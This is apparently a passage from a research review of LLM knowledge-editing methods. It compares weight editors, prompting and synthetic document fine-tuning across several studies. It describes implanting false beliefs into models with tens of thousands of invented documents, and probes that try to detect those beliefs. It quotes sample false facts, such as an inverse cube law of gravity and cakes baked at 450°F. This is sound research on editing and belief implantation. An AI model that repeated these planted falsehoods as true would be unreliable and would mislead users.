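Facts can change more than once, and sometimes change back, as the US presidency did in 2025. To test such changes, Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts in three rounds. The first installed the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored them. The table shows how often the model chose the latest target when given no passage.

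| Editor | First round (%) | Second round (%) | Third round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

AlphaEdit's third round used the same edits as its first but scored 23 points lower. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave traces that make later edits less effective. That may be true, but by the third round the model had also received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and AlphaEdit's reliability falls over long sequences even when no fact is edited twice. A fairer comparison would first make 2,000 edits to unrelated facts and then install the correct answers once.

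### Whether multiple choice is closer to real use

Multiple-choice tests resemble some real use because they show the model the old answer before it responds. Few users ask an assistant to choose between two lettered answers, but they often mention one they half remember, such as "Wasn't it Aubert?" Ordinary benchmark questions never mention the old answer.

Otherwise, multiple choice is just a different test, and its results depend a lot on the format. Gu and colleagues tried three prompt templates on the unedited model. It chose the new answer about 40% of the time with two options and about 50% when it could also say it was uncertain. This is strange because a third option should normally draw choices away from the other two. An irrelevant passage about a Scottish country house lowered the unedited model's figure from 33.7% to 17.6%.

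UltraEdit and RLEdit lead the unedited model by 4 to 8 points, which means little when the format has effects this large. Gu and colleagues write that both editors fall below the unedited model, but their table puts them slightly above it. They may mean the version with the "uncertain" option, which models edited with these two methods chose much more often. AlphaEdit's lead of 46 points is too large for the format to explain.

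AlphaEdit also did worse at multiple choice in the test by Jung and colleagues, where it scored 17 points lower than it did for written answers. Multiple choice is still a useful addition because it is quick to score. Gu and colleagues scored a set of answers in less than a minute, whereas an LLM judge marking them one at a time would have needed almost 11 hours.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

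Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how far an implanted fact behaves like one that a model learned in its original training. They call this "belief depth". Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the models in most editing studies. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
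| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each fact came with several paragraphs of background explaining why it was true and what followed from it. This background settles some of the consequences that a one-sentence edit leaves open.

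The team compared prompting, weight editing and synthetic document fine-tuning. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the team used the best one. For weight editing, they split the background into single statements and applied AlphaEdit to each. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on invented documents that treat the fact as true. A language model wrote 40,000 of these for each fact, averaging about 500 tokens and including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The team mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model using LoRA.

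One implanted fact is that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The testers asked about it indirectly, through tasks where the temperature mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven; questions about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries; and rough estimates that depended on it, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another Claude model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the team discarded unclear replies.

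Prompting and synthetic documents both changed the replies on most of these tests, except for egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and often installed one detail of the story without the rest.

This was a hard test for AlphaEdit, which works on short statements with a clear subject and object. One fact was the margin of a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas. A statement with enough context to identify the vote was too long for AlphaEdit to store cleanly, and a shorter one left the vote unclear. Using more rewordings of each statement did not consistently improve the results. The result supports the earlier finding that weight editors do badly with passages and events, but it is weaker evidence about how well they correct a single name or date.

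The researchers also varied how many distinct instructions they used to generate the training documents, while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same background text. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect ones. A benchmark with only direct questions would therefore have rated models trained on more and less varied documents about equally.

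### Long tasks and arguments

Some of these tasks are much longer than a benchmark question. In one, the user asks the model to improve a failing share-trading program, lists five software tools and sets several requirements. The implanted false fact is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The user mentions orders clustering at certain percentages, but not Fibonacci. The model trained on synthetic documents wrote a full plan with code that used the theory, and cited the invented researcher from its training documents. The prompted model also used the theory.

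The two methods gave different results in three tests that challenged the fact. In the first, the system prompt included the sentence "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text based on the false fact. In the third, a Claude model argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

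Prompted models often gave up the fact under this pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and some defended it by citing details from the invented background. These models did worst on egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Earlier work also found that edits can fail when a user keeps objecting, as GRACE's did in HalluEditBench. Xie and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that edited models returned to their old answers when testers designed prompts to elicit them.

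Whether a model fails by dropping an edited fact when someone argues against it depends on the fact. All the facts that Slocum and colleagues challenged in this way were false, so a model that dropped one after hearing a good argument was reasoning well. An operator who has made a true correction wants the model to keep it when a user mistakenly objects, but also to accept a later change. A test of both behaviours would need true corrections, with good and bad arguments against them.

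### Looking inside the model

A model might also repeat an implanted fact while representing it differently from the facts it learned in training. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to distinguish true from false statements about general knowledge. They then applied it to the implanted facts. When the facts had been implanted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for egregious facts.

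In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model. This time they trained the probes to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements, then tested them on facts left out of that training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

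Detection does not prove that the model "disbelieves" a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probes responded to this difference. Passing the first test is weak evidence that a fact will survive in use, since prompted facts passed it but the model abandoned them when challenged.

### What synthetic documents cost

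Synthetic documents gave the best results in the study, but they are a poor replacement for an ordinary model-editing method. Generating them cost about $80 per fact, so 1,000 corrections would cost about $80,000 before training. A cheaper model reduced this to about $16 per fact, and plausible facts needed fewer documents. Except in the stricter probe test, the team implanted one fact at a time, so the main results don't show how well the method would work for a long list of corrections.

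Training on synthetic documents made models bring up the implanted fact when nobody had asked about it. For example, a model trained on a fact about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. A locality test made of short factual questions would probably miss this. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. The final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

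How plausible the model finds a fact before training predicts fairly well whether the method will work. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false version explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. For events after the training data ended, some of the apparent success was present before editing. These events were real but surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the unedited model already found it plausible that they had not happened.

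### Models that reason before answering

Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They allowed up to 1,024 tokens per response and used an LLM to judge the responses. The table gives results on zsRE, apparently for 100 facts. SCR is their retrieval baseline.

| Method | Reliability, single edits (%) | Reliability, sequential edits (%) | Portability, sequential edits (%) |
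|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 | 7.6 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| GRACE | 31 | 38 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85 | 90 | 45.3 |

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason in this way, AlphaEdit's reliability was 83% for single edits and 84% after 200 edits. The edited fact therefore survived about half as often in the reasoning model. Ren and colleagues report a smaller gap because they compare AlphaEdit's average over all four measures on the reasoning model (24.2%) with its average on the ordinary model after more than 1,000 edits (35.5%). After 200 edits, the ordinary model's average was about 45%.

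The token limit can't explain most of the failures, because the same model answered 85% to 90% of the questions correctly when SCR supplied the fact. AlphaEdit hadn't ruined the model's ability to reason either. After 100 edits, the model averaged 53.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.5% before editing. With ROME, its average fell to 50.7% after 10 edits and to zero after 100.

Transcripts show how a model can lose the edited answer as it reasons. One edit changes the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, from Oedipus to Dagobert, a Frankish king. The model's reasoning opens with "Dagobert?" and continues "Wait, no". It then decides that Eteocles was himself a Frankish king and answers Clovis I, which is neither the edited answer nor the correct one. Another edit places the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax. The model decides that Hornax must be the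 star's name and gives the old answer, Hercules. A third edit makes the Persian king Darius III the spouse of Atreus, another figure from Greek myth, and the model concludes that no record of such a marriage exists.

In the first two cases, the model gives the edited answer at once and then reasons its way to a different one. Yang and colleagues saw the same weakness when they let ordinary models decide where to stop, and many kept writing after a correct answer. A reasoning model nearly always keeps writing after its first thought, so a test that examined only the opening words would miss the failure. But these are single examples, and Ren and colleagues do not report how often each kind of failure occurs. The edits also state false facts, and in the Darius case the model was right to reject one. A true correction might survive better, because further reasoning would be less likely to turn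 up facts that contradict it.

Reasoning doesn't undo every implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. They told it to be critical and look for contradictions, but longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted facts. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When asked about baking cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still recommended the implanted 450°F. The model, facts and method all differ from those in the AlphaEdit test, so we can't tell from these two tests which of them explains the different results.

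### Where the tests agree and disagree

AlphaEdit is the only editor in all four papers, and its rank varies widely. For negation, the ranking uses the average of the two scores that should be high minus the average of the two that should be low.

| Test | AlphaEdit's rank | Methods ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Negation (CounterFact, Llama) | 6th of 9 | MEMIT and four variants of it |
| True or false (CounterFact, Llama) | 1st of 9 | None |
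| Old or new answer | 1st of 3 | None |
| Related tasks | Last of 3 | Prompting, synthetic documents |
| Reasoning model (zsRE, reliability) | 2nd of 9 | SCR |

The nine editors rank in partly opposite orders on the first two tests, even though both tests used the same edits on the same model. The rank correlation is −0.42 on CounterFact and −0.10 on zsRE. With only nine editors, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but there is no sign of agreement. A likely reason is that scores on both tests depend on how strongly an edit ties the subject to the new answer. A strong tie helps the model accept "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" as true, but also makes it write "English" after "is not". A change that raises an editor's score on one test could therefore lower its score on the other.

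Multiple choice ranks AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit in the same order as teacher forcing, exact match and the LLM judge. But UltraEdit is 42 points behind AlphaEdit in multiple choice and only 6 points behind under teacher forcing. The teacher-forced scores would have been enough to pick the best of the three, but they would have badly misled anyone who settled for UltraEdit because it seemed nearly as good.

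The clearest result across the tests is that a model uses a new fact better when the fact is in its prompt than when it has been edited into the model. In the multiple-choice test, a supporting passage helped the unedited model more than any of the three editors did. On the reasoning model, SCR's reliability was about twice AlphaEdit's, and prompting beat AlphaEdit on related tasks. Prompting lost its advantage only when someone told the model to doubt the fact or argued against it, and in those cases the synthetic documents did better.
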